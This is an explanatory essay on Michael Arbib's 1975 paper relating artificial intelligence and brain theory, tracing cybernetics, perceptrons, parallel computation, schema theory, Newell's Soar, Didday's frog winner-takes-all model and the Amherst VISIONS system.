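# Michael Arbib's "Artificial Intelligence and Brain Theory: Unities and Diversities" (1975)

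## The essay, its author and the two fields in 1975

"Artificial Intelligence and Brain Theory: Unities and Diversities" is an essay by Michael Arbib, a mathematician and brain modeller at the University of Massachusetts at Amherst. It appeared in 1975 in the *Annals of Biomedical Engineering* (volume 3, pages 238–274). Artificial intelligence (AI) was by then an established branch of computer science, whose practitioners wrote programs to do things that people need intelligence to do. "Brain theory" was Arbib's name for the study of how brains work using mathematical and computer models, which had to be consistent with evidence from anatomy, physiology and behaviour.

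Arbib's thesis, as the title suggests, is that AI and brain theory share a subject but differ in the machinery they deal with. Both study how a system can perceive its surroundings and act sensibly in them, so each has something to teach the other. But the AI programmer of 1975 wrote for a computer that did one thing at a time, while the brain modeller had to explain many neurons, and whole brain regions, all active at once. This account is based on Arbib's neighbouring papers and later retrospectives and on the University of Massachusetts at Amherst's *Computer Planning Document* (1975), not on the essay itself.

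Fifty years later, in *Artificial intelligence meets brain theory (again)*, Arbib (2025) cited the essay as the earliest of three sources for his schema theory, which describes the mind as a network of interacting functional units.

### From mathematics to the brain

Arbib came to the study of the brain through mathematics. He grew up in Australia and took an honours degree in pure mathematics at Sydney, where he wrote a thesis on Turing machines, finite automata and neural nets that already considered computers and brains together. He received his doctorate from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 1963, according to i3S's *Michael Arbib Brief Curriculum Vitae*.

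MIT suited those interests. Norbert Wiener, one of Arbib's advisers, had named cybernetics in a 1948 book and defined it as the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Its central idea is feedback. As a hand reaches for a cup, the nervous system keeps measuring the gap between where the hand is and where it should be, and corrects the movement to shrink that gap. A thermostat does the same with temperature. If the same mathematics describes both, engineers and physiologists have a subject in common.

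The other great influence was Warren McCulloch, a neurophysiologist who had worked out, with the logician Walter Pitts, how networks of idealised neurons could carry out logical operations. In a memoir passage reproduced by the blog Man Without Qualities (2018), Arbib wrote that McCulloch contributed more to his graduate education than any other professor at MIT, partly by letting him talk to the laboratory's visitors. The memoir, *From cybernetics to brain theory, and more* (2018), traces how the work of Wiener, McCulloch and Pitts, and the mathematician John von Neumann influenced AI, robotics, computational neuroscience and several other fields. Arbib took part in this history, and he naturally sees the similarities between these fields more readily than someone who came to AI from a different background.

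After five years at Stanford, Arbib moved to Amherst in 1970, and three pieces of work from the next two years lead fairly directly to the essay. The first, *The Organization of Action-Oriented Memory for a Perceiving System. Part I* (Arbib and Didday, 1971), proposed a model of the brain as a layered computer. Some layers register sensory features, and others hold clusters of "output features", which determine actions. Long-term memory is whatever links the two, so that the sight of an object calls up actions suited to it. Short-term memory is continuing activity in the output clusters, which can keep an action ready even when nothing in the present input calls for it, as when an animal remains prepared to deal with something that has passed out of sight. This emphasis on action differs from much work on perception, then and since, which stops at naming the object.

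In a 1972 paper, "Toward an automata theory of brains", Arbib asked how automata theory would have to change over the next 25 years to help explain how brains process information. Automata theory studies abstract machines that move from one internal state to another as inputs arrive. It had grown partly out of McCulloch and Pitts's model neurons, but Arbib complained that it no longer dealt with the brain.

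Arbib then wrote a book for a wider public, *The Metaphorical Brain* (Wiley-Interscience, 1972), subtitled *An Introduction to Cybernetics as Artificial Intelligence and Brain Theory*. The essay's title repeated the pairing of artificial intelligence and brain theory three years later, and in 2025 Arbib still cited the book's subtitle to explain the "again" in the title of his newer paper.

The subtitle also makes a disputable claim, that AI is one of two halves of cybernetics. Few people in the large AI laboratories would have described their work as part of cybernetics. John McCarthy, who coined the phrase "artificial intelligence", later wrote that he had done so partly to escape association with cybernetics. The word kept more of its standing among biologists. The German journal *Kybernetik*, founded in 1961, covered information processing and control "in both organisms and automata".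 Its founding editor, Werner Reichardt, published there on the eye of the horseshoe crab and on how flies respond to visual motion. The journal became *Biological Cybernetics* in 1975, the year of Arbib's essay.

### Artificial intelligence: symbols, one step at a time

Nearly all AI programs in the mid-1970s handled symbols, which are tokens that stand for something, such as a block, a table or the relation "on top of". The programmer wrote facts as strings of these tokens and supplied rules for turning some strings into others. The program then reasoned by searching for which rule to apply to which fact to get closer to the answer.

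The classic example is the General Problem Solver, which Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon described in 1959. The program compares the present situation with the goal, picks out a difference between them, and looks for an operation that reduces differences of that sort. If the operation can't yet be carried out, the program makes enabling it a new goal and repeats the process. For example, leaving a room requires going through the door, which requires being at the door, so the first step is to walk there. In *Schemas vs. Symbols*, Arbib (2021) recalled comparing this approach with his own in several conversations with Newell and Simon between 1963 and the early 1990s. He objected that their tradition included no close study of processing spread over many units at once, let alone of where in the brain the parts of a computation might take place.

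The leading laboratories were ambitious. At MIT, Minsky and Papert's *Artificial Intelligence Progress Report* (1972) covered research on vision, language and "other problems of intelligence", and presented technical results alongside their own views on the theory of intelligence. Their *Proposal to ARPA for Continued Research on A.I. for 1973* (1973) requested more money from the Advanced Research Projects Agency, the Defense Department office that paid for much of the field. Its milestones included a demonstration joining language, vision and action in a single system.

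Day-to-day work was on a smaller scale. Fishman, one of Arbib's colleagues at Amherst, had studied automatic deduction on a database of family relationships, with about 400 stated facts and 100 general axioms. With the older methods, a single problem took between 15 milliseconds and a minute of computer time. Fishman found a better way to search the same facts, which cut the time for the hardest problem from a minute to two and a half seconds. But the database was tiny, and Fishman's next system was to start with 1,000 assertions and reach 10,000 over several years.

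The field had become mainly concerned with what a program should know and in what form. Arbib (1976), in *Artificial Intelligence*, wrote that the current emphasis was on the representation of knowledge, and predicted growing attention to learning and to computation by many cooperating units. The Amherst planners had remarked in January 1975 that "surprisingly little AI research has focused on learning".

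All these programs ran on serial computers, which do one step at a time, whereas parallel computers do many steps at once in separate units. The Amherst vision group had designed a parallel process but was simulating it on a serial machine. The first stage took a picture of 256 by 256 points and condensed it through successive layers, for instance by averaging neighbouring points until a 16 by 16 grid remained. The averages within a layer don't depend on one another, so a machine with enough processors could compute them all at once. The group had a PDP-15, a minicomputer with 32K words of core memory, half as many words as the picture has points. It fetched portions of the picture from disc and processed them in sequence. Simple averaging took about 20 seconds. Finding lines or separating textures, which required repeated passes up and down the layers, could take 25 minutes. The researchers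 wrote that they might seek money to build some of the process as parallel hardware.

### Brain theory, and what *Perceptrons* proved

Brain modellers used the same serial computers. What differed was the thing they simulated. The usual starting point was some descendant of the McCulloch–Pitts neuron, a unit that receives inputs x₁, x₂ and so on, each of them 1 (on) or 0 (off). The unit multiplies each input by a weight w, which represents the strength of the connection, and fires if the total reaches a threshold θ:

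w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ ≥ θ

With two inputs, both weighted 1, and a threshold of 2, the unit fires only when both inputs are on, so it computes the logical "and". With a threshold of 1, it computes "or". A computer simulates a network by calculating every unit's total from the current state of the others, updating all the units, and repeating. The brain modeller then checks whether the pattern of activity resembles what physiologists record and whether the wiring resembles what anatomists see.

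That second requirement took up most of the effort. The final version of the Amherst group's model of the hippocampus, a brain structure important for memory, had only 300 program instructions, but Kilmer and Olinski, who built it, had generated thousands for preliminary networks before they found a suitable pattern of connections. Others in the group were modelling the cerebellum, the adaptation of the visual cortex and stereoscopic vision. They were also designing a programming language for networks of up to 90,000 connections, a tiny fraction of the number in a real brain.

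Engineers had been interested in such networks for a different reason, which was that the weights can change. In the late 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt introduced the perceptron, a network that adjusts its weights after each mistake until it classifies its examples correctly, provided that some setting of the weights does so. For some tasks, no setting does. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, the two heads of the MIT laboratory, published *Perceptrons*, a mathematical study of what these devices can and cannot compute.

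For example, suppose a single unit must fire when exactly one of its two inputs is on. It must not fire when both inputs are off, so θ must be greater than zero. It must fire when either input alone is on, so w₁ and w₂ must each be at least θ. But then w₁ + w₂ is at least 2θ, which is more than θ, so the unit also fires when both inputs are on. No choice of weights works, so training cannot find one.

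Minsky and Papert proved much more general results about perceptrons in which a layer of fixed detectors, each connected to some of the points in a picture, feeds one adjustable unit. For example, such a perceptron can tell whether the number of dark points is odd only if at least one detector is connected to every point in the picture.

Arbib said in 2021 that many readers took Minsky and Papert's book as proof that artificial neural networks must fail even at tasks that were simple compared with those of the symbolic AI of the day. He thought the book had shown the limits only of simple perceptrons, which have a single layer of adjustable connections running forward from the inputs. He cited his 1969 review of the book for this view, so he had reached it before neural networks succeeded.

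Arbib was right about the mathematics. Suppose two more units sit between the inputs and the output, one firing when at least one input is on and the other when both are. If the output unit fires when the first is active and the second is not, it detects that exactly one input is on, which it could not do without the intermediate units. But the pessimists had a practical point in 1969, because Rosenblatt's rule does not say how to set the weights of those units, and a good general method came into wide use only in the 1980s. Minsky and Papert wrote that they expected the extension to many layers to be sterile. Their theorems left the question open, and they offered this prediction, which proved wrong, as an intuition that needed investigating.

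*Perceptrons* also mattered less to brain modellers than to engineers. An engineer who wants a machine to read characters can drop neural networks and try another technique, but a modeller who wants to know how the hippocampus works cannot, because the hippocampus is made of neurons. Its wiring, which has several stages and return connections, is also nothing like a simple perceptron. In January 1975, more than five years after the book came out, the Amherst planners listed five people under neural net systems, more than under any other heading.

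### The Amherst group

i3S credits Arbib with founding both the Department of Computer and Information Science at Amherst and its doctoral programme in 1970. The computing plan that the University of Massachusetts at Amherst produced in January 1975 bears the name of the department's "Cybernetics Group", and it covers automatic deduction and machine vision as well as neural nets and recordings from animals' brains. Arbib's umbrella term, which most of the AI world would have declined to stand under, was here the everyday name of a research group.

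The two fields also shared researchers. The same University of Massachusetts at Amherst plan lists Arbib and Kilmer under both. Each worked on neural nets and on models that were part neural network and part conventional program. Arbib was also helping to design an AI language that could express parallel activity, and Kilmer was studying how a program might learn procedures from descriptions of animals solving problems. Other researchers worked in only one field. Fishman is listed only under AI, with Ehrich, Hanson and Riseman on the vision system, while Spinelli ran a laboratory that recorded from the visual systems of cats and monkeys. An associated Center for Systems Neuroscience planned to take in four established biomedical researchers a year as fellows, to narrow the gap between theory and experiment.

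The group was short of computing power, especially for AI. Neural-net simulations could run on the university's large CYBER machine because they were mostly arithmetic. The AI work needed specialised languages such as INTERLISP and SAIL, which the planners expected CYBER to support poorly. They were trying to raise money for a PDP-10, which most big AI laboratories used, and for full membership of the ARPA network, the forerunner of the internet. Until then they hoped to borrow time on SUMEX-AIM, a Stanford computer shared by medical AI projects, over a telephone link so slow that sending one colour picture would have taken about two hours.

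## What AI and brain theory share, and where they differ

At Amherst, Hanson and Riseman used vision programs and Spinelli used recordings from cats to study how a pattern of light becomes knowledge of what is there. AI and brain theory share problems like this. A robot and a frog must both represent their surroundings, pick out what matters, choose an action and control the movement. In 1976 Arbib described AI as joining brain research, cognitive psychology and linguistics in studying the nature of intelligence.

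The two fields also agreed that an explanation should take the form of a working model. Saying that a viewer uses context to recognise a chair doesn't specify what the context consists of. In its January 1975 plan, the group at the University of Massachusetts at Amherst gave its vision system 20 attributes for each object and 20 relations for placing it among other objects. The prototype would handle scenes made from ten objects, and the group hoped to reach about 200 objects and 8,000 stored assertions over the next few years. Filling in such a table, or choosing every connection in a network, shows the modeller what the verbal theory left out.

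McCarthy (1971), in *Artificial Intelligence and Natural Intelligence*, wrote that the primitive state of knowledge in both AI and brain theory greatly affected the exchange between them, and that people performed many tasks for which nobody had a clear idea of a mechanism. A program that performs such a task at all is useful to a brain theorist because it provides a first candidate mechanism to test, even if the brain turns out to work differently.

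### Aims and evidence

An AI program succeeds when it does its job. Arbib's 1976 paper gave AI, alongside its scientific role, the practical role of supplying "specialized packets of intelligence" to augment people's own. The user of such a packet has no reason to care whether it works as a brain does, but that is a brain theorist's main concern. For example, a program that never forgot anything would be an excellent product but a poor model of human memory. Arbib still made this distinction in 2025, when he discussed how much detail about a rat's whiskers a robot builder needs.

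Because AI and brain theory differ in aim, they rely on different evidence. For example, a network that must fire when exactly one of its two inputs is on can be built in more than one way. The design given earlier has one intermediate unit for "at least one input on" and another for "both on". In an alternative design, one intermediate unit fires when only the left input is on, another fires when only the right one is, and the output unit fires when either of them does. The two networks give the same output for every input, so an engineer can choose whichever is cheaper.

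A brain theorist has to find out which of the two designs the animal has. The theorist can't tell from behaviour, but can tell by recording from the network's intermediate units. When both inputs are on, both of these units fire in the first design and neither fires in the second.

Real nervous systems make this much harder, and some of the Amherst group's programs helped gather such evidence. Karshmer's program plotted the firing times of two simultaneously recorded cells against each other, to test different models of how the cells might be connected. Lenherr's mapped the region of the visual field to which a cell responded. The laboratory computer first showed stimuli at random, gradually estimated the region from the cell's responses, and then favoured the stimuli most likely to have an effect. The planners also wanted AI techniques to help investigators search for possible networks that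 fitted both the anatomy and the physiology. They expected to start on these in two or three years.

### The adder and the door

The remaining difference is between serial programs and brains, in which many parts are active at once. This was Arbib's subject in talks he gave in January and April 1975 and published two years later. The difference need not matter in principle, because a serial computer can simulate a parallel one. But a programmer who has found a step-by-step way to do a task may wrongly conclude that the task has to be done step by step.

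Arbib's counterexample was addition, which is not inherently serial, although it looks that way. Schoolchildren add from right to left because each column may send a carry to the next, so nobody can finish a column without knowing whether a carry is coming in. With n-digit numbers, the carry may have to travel through all n columns. Engineers had already built circuits, called carry look-ahead adders, that compute the carries in parallel.

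One version works as follows. Take two binary numbers, written in 0s and 1s. Before any carry arrives, the two digits in a column already determine how the column will treat one:

- Two 1s send a carry to the left whatever comes in. Label the column *make*.
- Two 0s never send a carry. Label it *stop*.
- A 1 and a 0 send a carry only if one comes in. Label it *pass*.

A parallel circuit can label every column at once and then join neighbouring columns into pairs. A pair behaves like its left column if that column is *make* or *stop*, and like its right column if the left one is *pass*. The same rule joins two pairs into a stretch of four columns, two fours into eight, and so on.

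Adding 0111 and 0001 (seven and one) gives the labels *stop*, *pass*, *pass*, *make*. The usual method carries a 1 leftwards one column at a time. The joining rule takes two rounds to show that the three right-hand columns each send a carry and the leftmost does not, so the answer is 1000, or eight.

Each round doubles the length of the stretches, so the number of rounds grows with the logarithm of n:

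ordinary carrying: about n steps  
look-ahead: about log₂ n rounds

For 64-digit numbers, passing the carry along takes 64 steps, while joining stretches takes six rounds, since 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 64. (Labelling the columns and writing out the sum add a small fixed amount.) No circuit can do fundamentally better. A unit with two inputs can take account of two digits, two layers of such units can take account of four, and k layers can take account of 2ᵏ. The leftmost digit of the answer may depend on every digit of both numbers, so the number of layers has to grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of digits. The faster circuit needs more parts. To add 64-digit numbers by joining stretches that end at every column, it needs about 320 joining units, several times as many parts as a circuit that passes the carry along. This suits a brain, which has a great many slow components.

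The adder is a better example than the picture-averaging in the Amherst vision system because averaging is obviously suited to parallel computation, whereas each step in adding numbers seems to depend on the one before. That dependence comes from the method taught in school, not from addition itself. By the same reasoning, writing a program that examines a scene one region at a time does not show that vision has to work that way.

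But the adder example does not prove that every serial method has a fast parallel replacement. In January 1975, the month of Arbib's first talk, the computer scientist Richard Ladner published a result that suggests some do not. It concerns the task of working out the output of a circuit of "and", "or" and "not" units, given its inputs. The obvious method is to go through the units in order. Ladner showed that if a parallel machine of practicable size could always do this drastically faster, the same would hold for every problem that serial computers can solve efficiently, which most computer scientists doubt. So the adder example only shifts the burden of proof to those who claim that a mental task must be serial, and each task still has to be examined individually.

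Arbib admitted a more everyday limit on parallel processing. A person must walk to a door before going through it. Any animal or machine acting in the world must take such steps in order, and extra processors can't change that. The General Problem Solver was good at finding sequences of this kind. Each step still leaves plenty of room for parallel work. A person walking to the door is moving both legs, keeping their balance, watching for obstacles and perhaps already reaching for the handle.

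### "Airplanes don't flap their wings"

An AI researcher could accept all of this and still see no reason to study brains. According to Arbib, many AI researchers defended that position from at least the 1960s to the 1990s with the slogan "airplanes don't flap their wings". People learned to fly by building something unlike a bird, and they might also build intelligence without copying the brain.

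Some people who took the brain seriously also doubted the connection. In February 1975 the SIGART Newsletter, which served the AI members of the main American computing society, printed a tutorial comparing human and computer vision. A. Harry Klopf, an Air Force researcher, replied in June by asking whether AI bore any fundamentally important relation to natural intelligence, or whether comparing them was like comparing four-legged animals with four-wheeled vehicles. Klopf had his own theory of the brain, in which individual neurons seek something like pleasure and avoid something like pain. His theory later became the starting point for a project at Amherst where Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton did early work on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from reward.

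Arbib replied to the slogan most fully in his 1993 review of Allen Newell's 1990 book *Unified Theories of Cognition*. The review, parts of which he republished with light edits in 2021, sets out three positions.

The view Arbib calls "extreme AI" is that thinking rests on basic processes such as pattern recognition, search, memory and inference, which researchers can describe without referring to the machinery that carries them out. On this view, whatever they learn by programming a serial computer is therefore equally true of the human mind.

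Arbib mentions "neurochemical reductionism" mainly to mark the other extreme. This is the view that no account of human thought is complete without neurochemistry, because mood and motivation affect thinking, drugs alter mood, and many drugs act by binding to receptors on neurons. Its weakness is the requirement of completeness, since a theory can leave out receptors and still explain a great deal about how someone catches a ball.

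Arbib's position lies between them. He argues that cognitive science should describe the mind as a set of interacting functional units, which he calls schemas. A schema for recognising a ball, for example, is defined by what it does. Often the only evidence about a schema will come from behaviour, but Arbib assumes that many schemas are active at once, as brain regions are.

The reply to the slogan is that planes and birds do have something in common, and aerodynamics describes it. For steady flight, the upward force on a wing is

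L = ½ρv²SC

where ρ is the density of the air, v the speed, S the wing's area, and C a number that depends on the wing's shape and its angle to the air. The equation holds for an airliner and for a gliding albatross. Their different wings come in through S and C, so a single theory explains both why each of them stays up and why they look so different. Arbib hoped that schemas would do the same for brains and computers.

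Arbib's argument works well against extreme AI, though the slogan that a plane can fly without resembling a bird already undermines that position. If the slogan is right, building planes does not by itself reveal how birds fly, and writing a program that solves problems does not by itself reveal how people solve them. The argument doesn't affect engineers who only want a useful program, and Arbib didn't claim it did. He wrote that not all good cognitive science, let alone all AI, has to be cognitive neuroscience.

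The analogy with aerodynamics is weaker as a description of what Arbib offered. Aerodynamics gives numerical predictions for any wing, whereas schema theory supplied a vocabulary and a way of building models, but no equation that applied as broadly. Arbib called the approach a hope and a research strategy that was "by no means universally established".

Arbib's paper includes a procedure for connecting schemas to the brain. The modeller first proposes where in the brain a schema resides. A schema may extend over several regions, and one region may contribute to several schemas. Damage to those regions should then have predictable effects. If it doesn't, the modeller may have to replace the schema with several smaller ones in different places. Once the evidence supports the proposed locations, the modeller can ask whether the known wiring of a region could do what the schema requires. An AI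 programmer can use the same functional description of the schema but write it in any convenient language, without having to match the brain's anatomy.

### Newell's case for symbols

Newell thought psychologists were caught up in small disputes about particular experiments and neglected the mind as a whole. *Unified Theories of Cognition* offered a single system, Soar, as an example of what a complete theory might look like, and applied it to tasks ranging from split-second reactions to typing. Soar holds knowledge mostly as rules that act on symbols.

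Newell, Rosenbloom and Laird (1989), in *Symbolic architectures for cognition*, had explained why such a theory could leave out neurons. They described a person at several levels: goals and knowledge at the top, then symbols and the operations on them, then highly parallel neural circuits. A computer has the same upper levels with electronic circuits underneath. Cognitive science needs to discover the "architecture", the fixed set of mechanisms that lets the lower levels support the upper ones. The *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (2022) states the assumption behind this approach, that there are enough regularities above the neural level to capture the functionality of the human mind.

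Newell's published requirements for a theory of mind included that a brain could realise it. This is more careful than extreme AI, to which Arbib thought Newell's approach was "close". Newell and colleagues also wanted an architecture that works in real time and has several perceptual systems operating at once. Their architecture, Soar, applies all its matching rules in parallel and then selects one operation at a time, which is close to Arbib's picture of parallel work within a serial order.

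The Soar researchers' own timings also support the case for parallelism. *The Soar architecture as a basis for general intelligence* gives about 10 milliseconds for accessing a symbol, about 100 milliseconds for an elementary choice and about ten seconds for attaining a goal. A neuron takes roughly a millisecond to fire. An elementary choice therefore allows time for at most about a hundred neural events in sequence, so the brain has to do the rest of the work in parallel.

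Arbib thought this did not go far enough, and his objection to the General Problem Solver also applied to Newell's book. After Newell died in 1992, his collaborators Paul Rosenbloom and John Laird answered the book's reviewers in *On Unified Theories of Cognition* (1993). From the symbolic side, *Neuro-Soar*, a 1991 progress report, criticized neural-network research for largely neglecting the problem of building systems that can pursue a wide range of goals. It counted such systems among the major breakthroughs of symbolic AI, and the project was trying to give neural networks the same ability.

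Arbib differed from Newell and colleagues over how much the lower levels affect behaviour. Newell and colleagues granted that the architecture affects it. If the architecture supported a person's goals and knowledge perfectly, psychologists could predict behaviour from those alone, and there would be no slips of the tongue or perceptual illusions to explain. They also allowed that some features of behaviour come from neural functioning, though they expected most of the psychologically interesting ones to come from the architecture. Arbib expected the organisation of the brain to matter much more.

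In 1991, Melvyn Goodale, David Milner and colleagues described a woman who, after carbon monoxide poisoning, could not report which way a slot was tilted but could post a card through it accurately. If a single central description of the slot had guided both her reports and her hand, losing it should have impaired both. Arbib's framework does not need such a description, because different schemas can hold different partial representations of the same object. A Soar modeller could also add a separate visual pathway for action, but the reason for adding it would have come from studying a damaged brain.

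## How each field was to help the other: schemas, cooperative computation and hybrid models

Arbib wanted a unit of description that a programmer could turn into code and a physiologist could look for in a brain. He developed the idea in stages. Arbib and Didday's 1971 model already linked the sight of an object to suitable actions. In *The Metaphorical Brain* (1972), Arbib compared the brain's picture of its surroundings to a cartoonist's stack of transparent slides, in which a figure can move without the background being redrawn. By 1981, in his handbook chapter *Perceptual Structures and Distributed Motor Control*, he had developed the slides into schemas. The fullest definition of a schema is in his 1993 review of Newell, which he partly reprinted in 2021, and it may go well beyond what he had in mind in 1975.

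### What a schema contains

A schema stores knowledge together with a process for applying it. The schema for "ball", for example, holds what is generally true of balls and a way of finding one in the visual input. Someone watching a red ball and a blue ball needs to keep track of both, so Arbib distinguished the schema from its instances, which are active copies. One instance holds the red ball's size, colour and velocity, and another holds the blue ball's.

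Visual input, such as a round red patch, can activate a schema instance. So can a goal, such as finding a lost ball, or other active instances. Each instance has an activity level, which represents confidence that the object is present in the case of a perceptual schema, and can represent readiness to act in the case of a motor schema, which controls a movement.

Perceptual schemas also supply the numbers that motor schemas need. When a person reaches for a cup, the cup's position determines where the arm should go, its size how wide the fingers should open, and its orientation how far the wrist should turn. The 1981 chapter includes a diagram of a hypothetical program for reaching and grasping, with solid lines for data and dashed lines for the signals that switch schemas on. Because data and activation signals are separate, the cup's size can reach the hand's controller before anything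 triggers the grasp. The chapter also describes controllers that make a large, fast movement to bring a limb close to its target and then use feedback to correct the remaining error.

Schemas can be wrong, so they have to change with experience. A learner can assemble a new schema from old ones and then tune it until it works as a unit, as happens when a beginner's separate movements become a skill.

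A computer can easily make copies by running the same program twice with different data, but a brain can't grow a second patch of cortex whenever another ball comes into view. In *Michael A. Arbib, The Metaphorical Brain 2*, a review of Arbib's 1989 book, Barnden (1998) called this a crucial problem and noted that Arbib freely admitted he had no account of how neural circuits could handle several instances of one schema. The best-developed examples avoided the problem. A toad's schema for barriers, for instance, had only one permanent instance. Arbib later suggested that an instance might often be just a stored set of values, with the schema using one set at a time. That would be easier to build from neurons, but the instances would no longer all be active at once.

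### Piaget's schemas and Minsky's frames

Arbib acknowledged in 2025 that he took the term "schema" from the psychologist Jean Piaget. For Piaget, a schema was a pattern of action, such as grasping, that a child applies to new objects and adjusts when it doesn't fit them. Arbib kept the emphasis on action, but it is uncertain how much else he kept. Barnden could not tell from Arbib's book how the two men's schemas differed.

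A closer parallel appeared in AI at almost the same time as Arbib's essay. In the memo *A Framework for Representing Knowledge*, published in a book in 1975, Minsky (1974) argued that most theories in AI and psychology broke knowledge into pieces that were too small. He proposed larger structures, called frames, for stereotyped situations such as a child's birthday party. A frame has slots for the details, and each slot starts with a default value that is replaced when better information is available. A living-room frame might include a sofa by default until the viewer sees that there isn't one.

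Minsky's frames and Arbib's schemas both combine facts with instructions for using them, and both explain how a viewer can recognise a scene from partial evidence. They differ in how they handle ambiguous evidence. A matching process tries to fit a frame to the scene, and if it fails, a network of related frames supplies a replacement. Rival schema instances, however, are active at the same time, and their activity levels determine which prevail. Minsky accepted that parallel processing was useful for detecting edges and textures, but suspected "fundamental limitations" on its usefulness in higher thought. He thought a serial process could be fast enough if it handled large structures as units.

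Minsky's position was reasonable in 1974. He complained that the alternative to serial symbolic theories was usually some kind of "holism" that never became a technical proposal. Arbib therefore needed a working mechanism by which many active units could reach a decision without a central controller, and he had one for the frog.

### A frog with two flies

The behaviour to be explained came from experiments David Ingle published in 1968. If something resembling a fly moves close to a frog's head, the frog snaps at it. If it is somewhat further away, the frog only turns towards it, and if it is further still, the frog does nothing. Ingle then showed frogs two "flies" within snapping range, each lively enough to provoke a snap on its own. Arbib (2003) recounts in *Rana computatrix to human language* that a frog either snapped at one of the flies, didn't snap at all, or snapped at the space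 between them.

A serial program would choose a fly by going down a list and remembering the best one so far. In a 1970 Stanford thesis and a 1976 paper, Richard Didday showed how to do it without a list. The tectum, the main visual area of a frog's midbrain, contains a map of the visual field, in which neighbouring cells respond to neighbouring places. In Didday's model, each fly excites the cells for its own location, and activity at one location suppresses activity at the others. The strongest signal survives and determines where the frog snaps. Engineers now call this a winner-takes-all circuit. No cell has to compare all the flies, which is what Arbib meant by cooperative computation, although the cells here mostly compete.

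A toy calculation, much simpler than Didday's model and with invented numbers, shows how the suppression works. Let unit A respond to one fly with a strength of 1.0 and unit B to the other with a strength of 0.8. At each step, both units simultaneously lose 0.2 times the other's value, and neither can fall below zero:

new A = A − 0.2 × B  
new B = B − 0.2 × A

| Step | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
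| 1 | 0.84 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.72 | 0.43 |
| 3 | 0.63 | 0.29 |
| 4 | 0.58 | 0.16 |
| 5 | 0.54 | 0.05 |
| 6 | 0.53 | 0.00 |

Each step makes the difference between the units a fifth larger and their sum a fifth smaller, so A's modest lead grows until B falls silent after six steps. Nothing then suppresses A, which stays at about 0.53.

If the units start equal, however, their difference stays at zero, and both fade without either winning. If they start nearly equal, at 1.00 and 0.99, the rule takes 14 steps to bring B to zero, and by then A has fallen to about 0.11. If a snap required a signal of 0.3, the frog would sit still in front of two flies. Ingle's frogs sometimes did this, but the numbers in this toy model are made up, so it isn't evidence of why.

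An older model by Pitts and McCulloch would predict the frogs' third response, snapping between the flies. It describes how the superior colliculus, the mammalian counterpart of the tectum, turns the eyes. The eye can stay still only when activity in the two halves of the colliculus balances. A light on the left upsets the balance, and the eye turns until the two halves balance again. With several targets, such a controller moves to their average position. If two flies were equally strong stimuli, one 30 degrees to the left and the other 10 degrees to the right, the frog would snap 10 degrees to the left, where there is no fly.

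Averaging works well when all the signals come from one large object, since its middle is a sensible place to look, but it is a poor way to choose between separate objects. Real frogs sometimes average anyway, so a model in which the frog always chooses one fly can't be the whole explanation either. Arbib suggested how one animal could do both. If competition between two schemas fails to produce a winner, both may send commands to the same turning circuit, which might then turn the animal in the average direction.

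### From flies to houses: VISIONS

VISIONS, the Amherst system for interpreting photographs of outdoor scenes, was the most ambitious attempt to extend the principle to a problem much harder than choosing between flies. In VISIONS, each schema instance represents a hypothesis, such as that a certain patch of the picture is a roof. Compatible hypotheses strengthen one another and incompatible ones compete. If one patch seems to be leaves, the brown column below it is more likely to be a tree trunk, and the trunk hypothesis in turn strengthens the leaves hypothesis.

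Draper, Collins and colleagues (1989) described a mature version in *The Schema System*. Simple routines first extracted lines and regions from the image, which could number over 4,000 lines and 300 regions for a typical natural scene. The system then started with one or more general schemas, such as "house scene". These predicted other objects and called up their schemas, which could call up more. Each schema instance ran as a separate process and posted its hypothesis on a "blackboard" that all the others could read. Each hypothesis included the object's name, the part of the image it would explain and the degree of confidence.

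In one example, a road instance and a foliage instance both labeled the same region, and the blackboard recorded the conflict. The system rated the road hypothesis as a belief, while the foliage hypothesis had no evidence. Instances could also use the results of finished instances, so a stop-sign schema could search beside the road without any change to the road schema.

The influence of brain theory on AI is well documented here. Draper and colleagues wrote that their interpretation of "schema" came mainly from a paper by Arbib, and they credited both Arbib and Minsky with influencing their system's earlier design. They borrowed an organisation rather than a neural mechanism. A scheduler woke sleeping processes when relevant messages arrived, and nobody proposed that a brain contains a blackboard with messages in a fixed format.

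Schemas helped the programmers by keeping all the knowledge about one kind of object, such as trees, in one place. In earlier blackboard systems, adding knowledge about one kind of object could disrupt the recognition of another, and schemas reduced that problem. They also allowed each kind of object to have its own tests. For example, counting distinct colours helps to identify a house but is nearly meaningless for a tree.

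The 1989 paper interpreted only seven images, of houses and roads, and the approach didn't become dominant in computer vision. In *Knowledge-Directed Vision*, Draper, Hanson and Riseman (1996) reviewed their own system and others like it and wrote that such systems had typically failed. One cause was that the routines for finding lines, shapes and depth weren't yet good enough. The other was control, the choice of which routine to run next, which nobody had treated as a problem in its own right. This second cause bears on cooperative computation, because competition between hypotheses can settle whether a patch is road or foliage, but somebody still had to write each schema's strategy for gathering the evidence.

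Barnden also raised a doubt about scale. A pale blob in a picture might suggest foliage or ice cream, but also a cloud, mashed potato, a hairdo or a smudge on the window. A complete visual system would have to let huge numbers of hypotheses compete quickly. If every hypothesis directly suppressed every other, ten of them would need 90 connections and a thousand would need 999,000. Cleverer wiring can reduce the number, but Barnden argued that someone had to demonstrate competition on a realistic scale. He noted that Arbib had essentially acknowledged the problem.

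### The plans of January 1975

VISIONS was much less like a society of schemas when Arbib wrote his essay. In the January 1975 plan from the University of Massachusetts at Amherst, it consisted of a preprocessor followed by a scene-analysis program, which would use Fishman's deductive system. The planners had not decided whether the scene-analysis program should be able to go back to the preprocessor for more information. The same document set out how the group hoped to combine AI with brain theory more generally, but several of its plans depended on money the group didn't have.

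The most direct combination was the "AI/neural hybrid", which would join two kinds of model. For some brain regions, researchers knew enough about the wiring to simulate a network of neurons. For others, they had little more than evidence of what went wrong after damage, so the planners proposed to write ordinary programs that reproduced each region's overall function. Arbib was developing a hybrid model of eye movements in visual perception, with a neural superior colliculus and an AI cortex. Kilmer's was to model the hippocampus's role in animal behaviour, with a neural hippocampus and an AI cortex.

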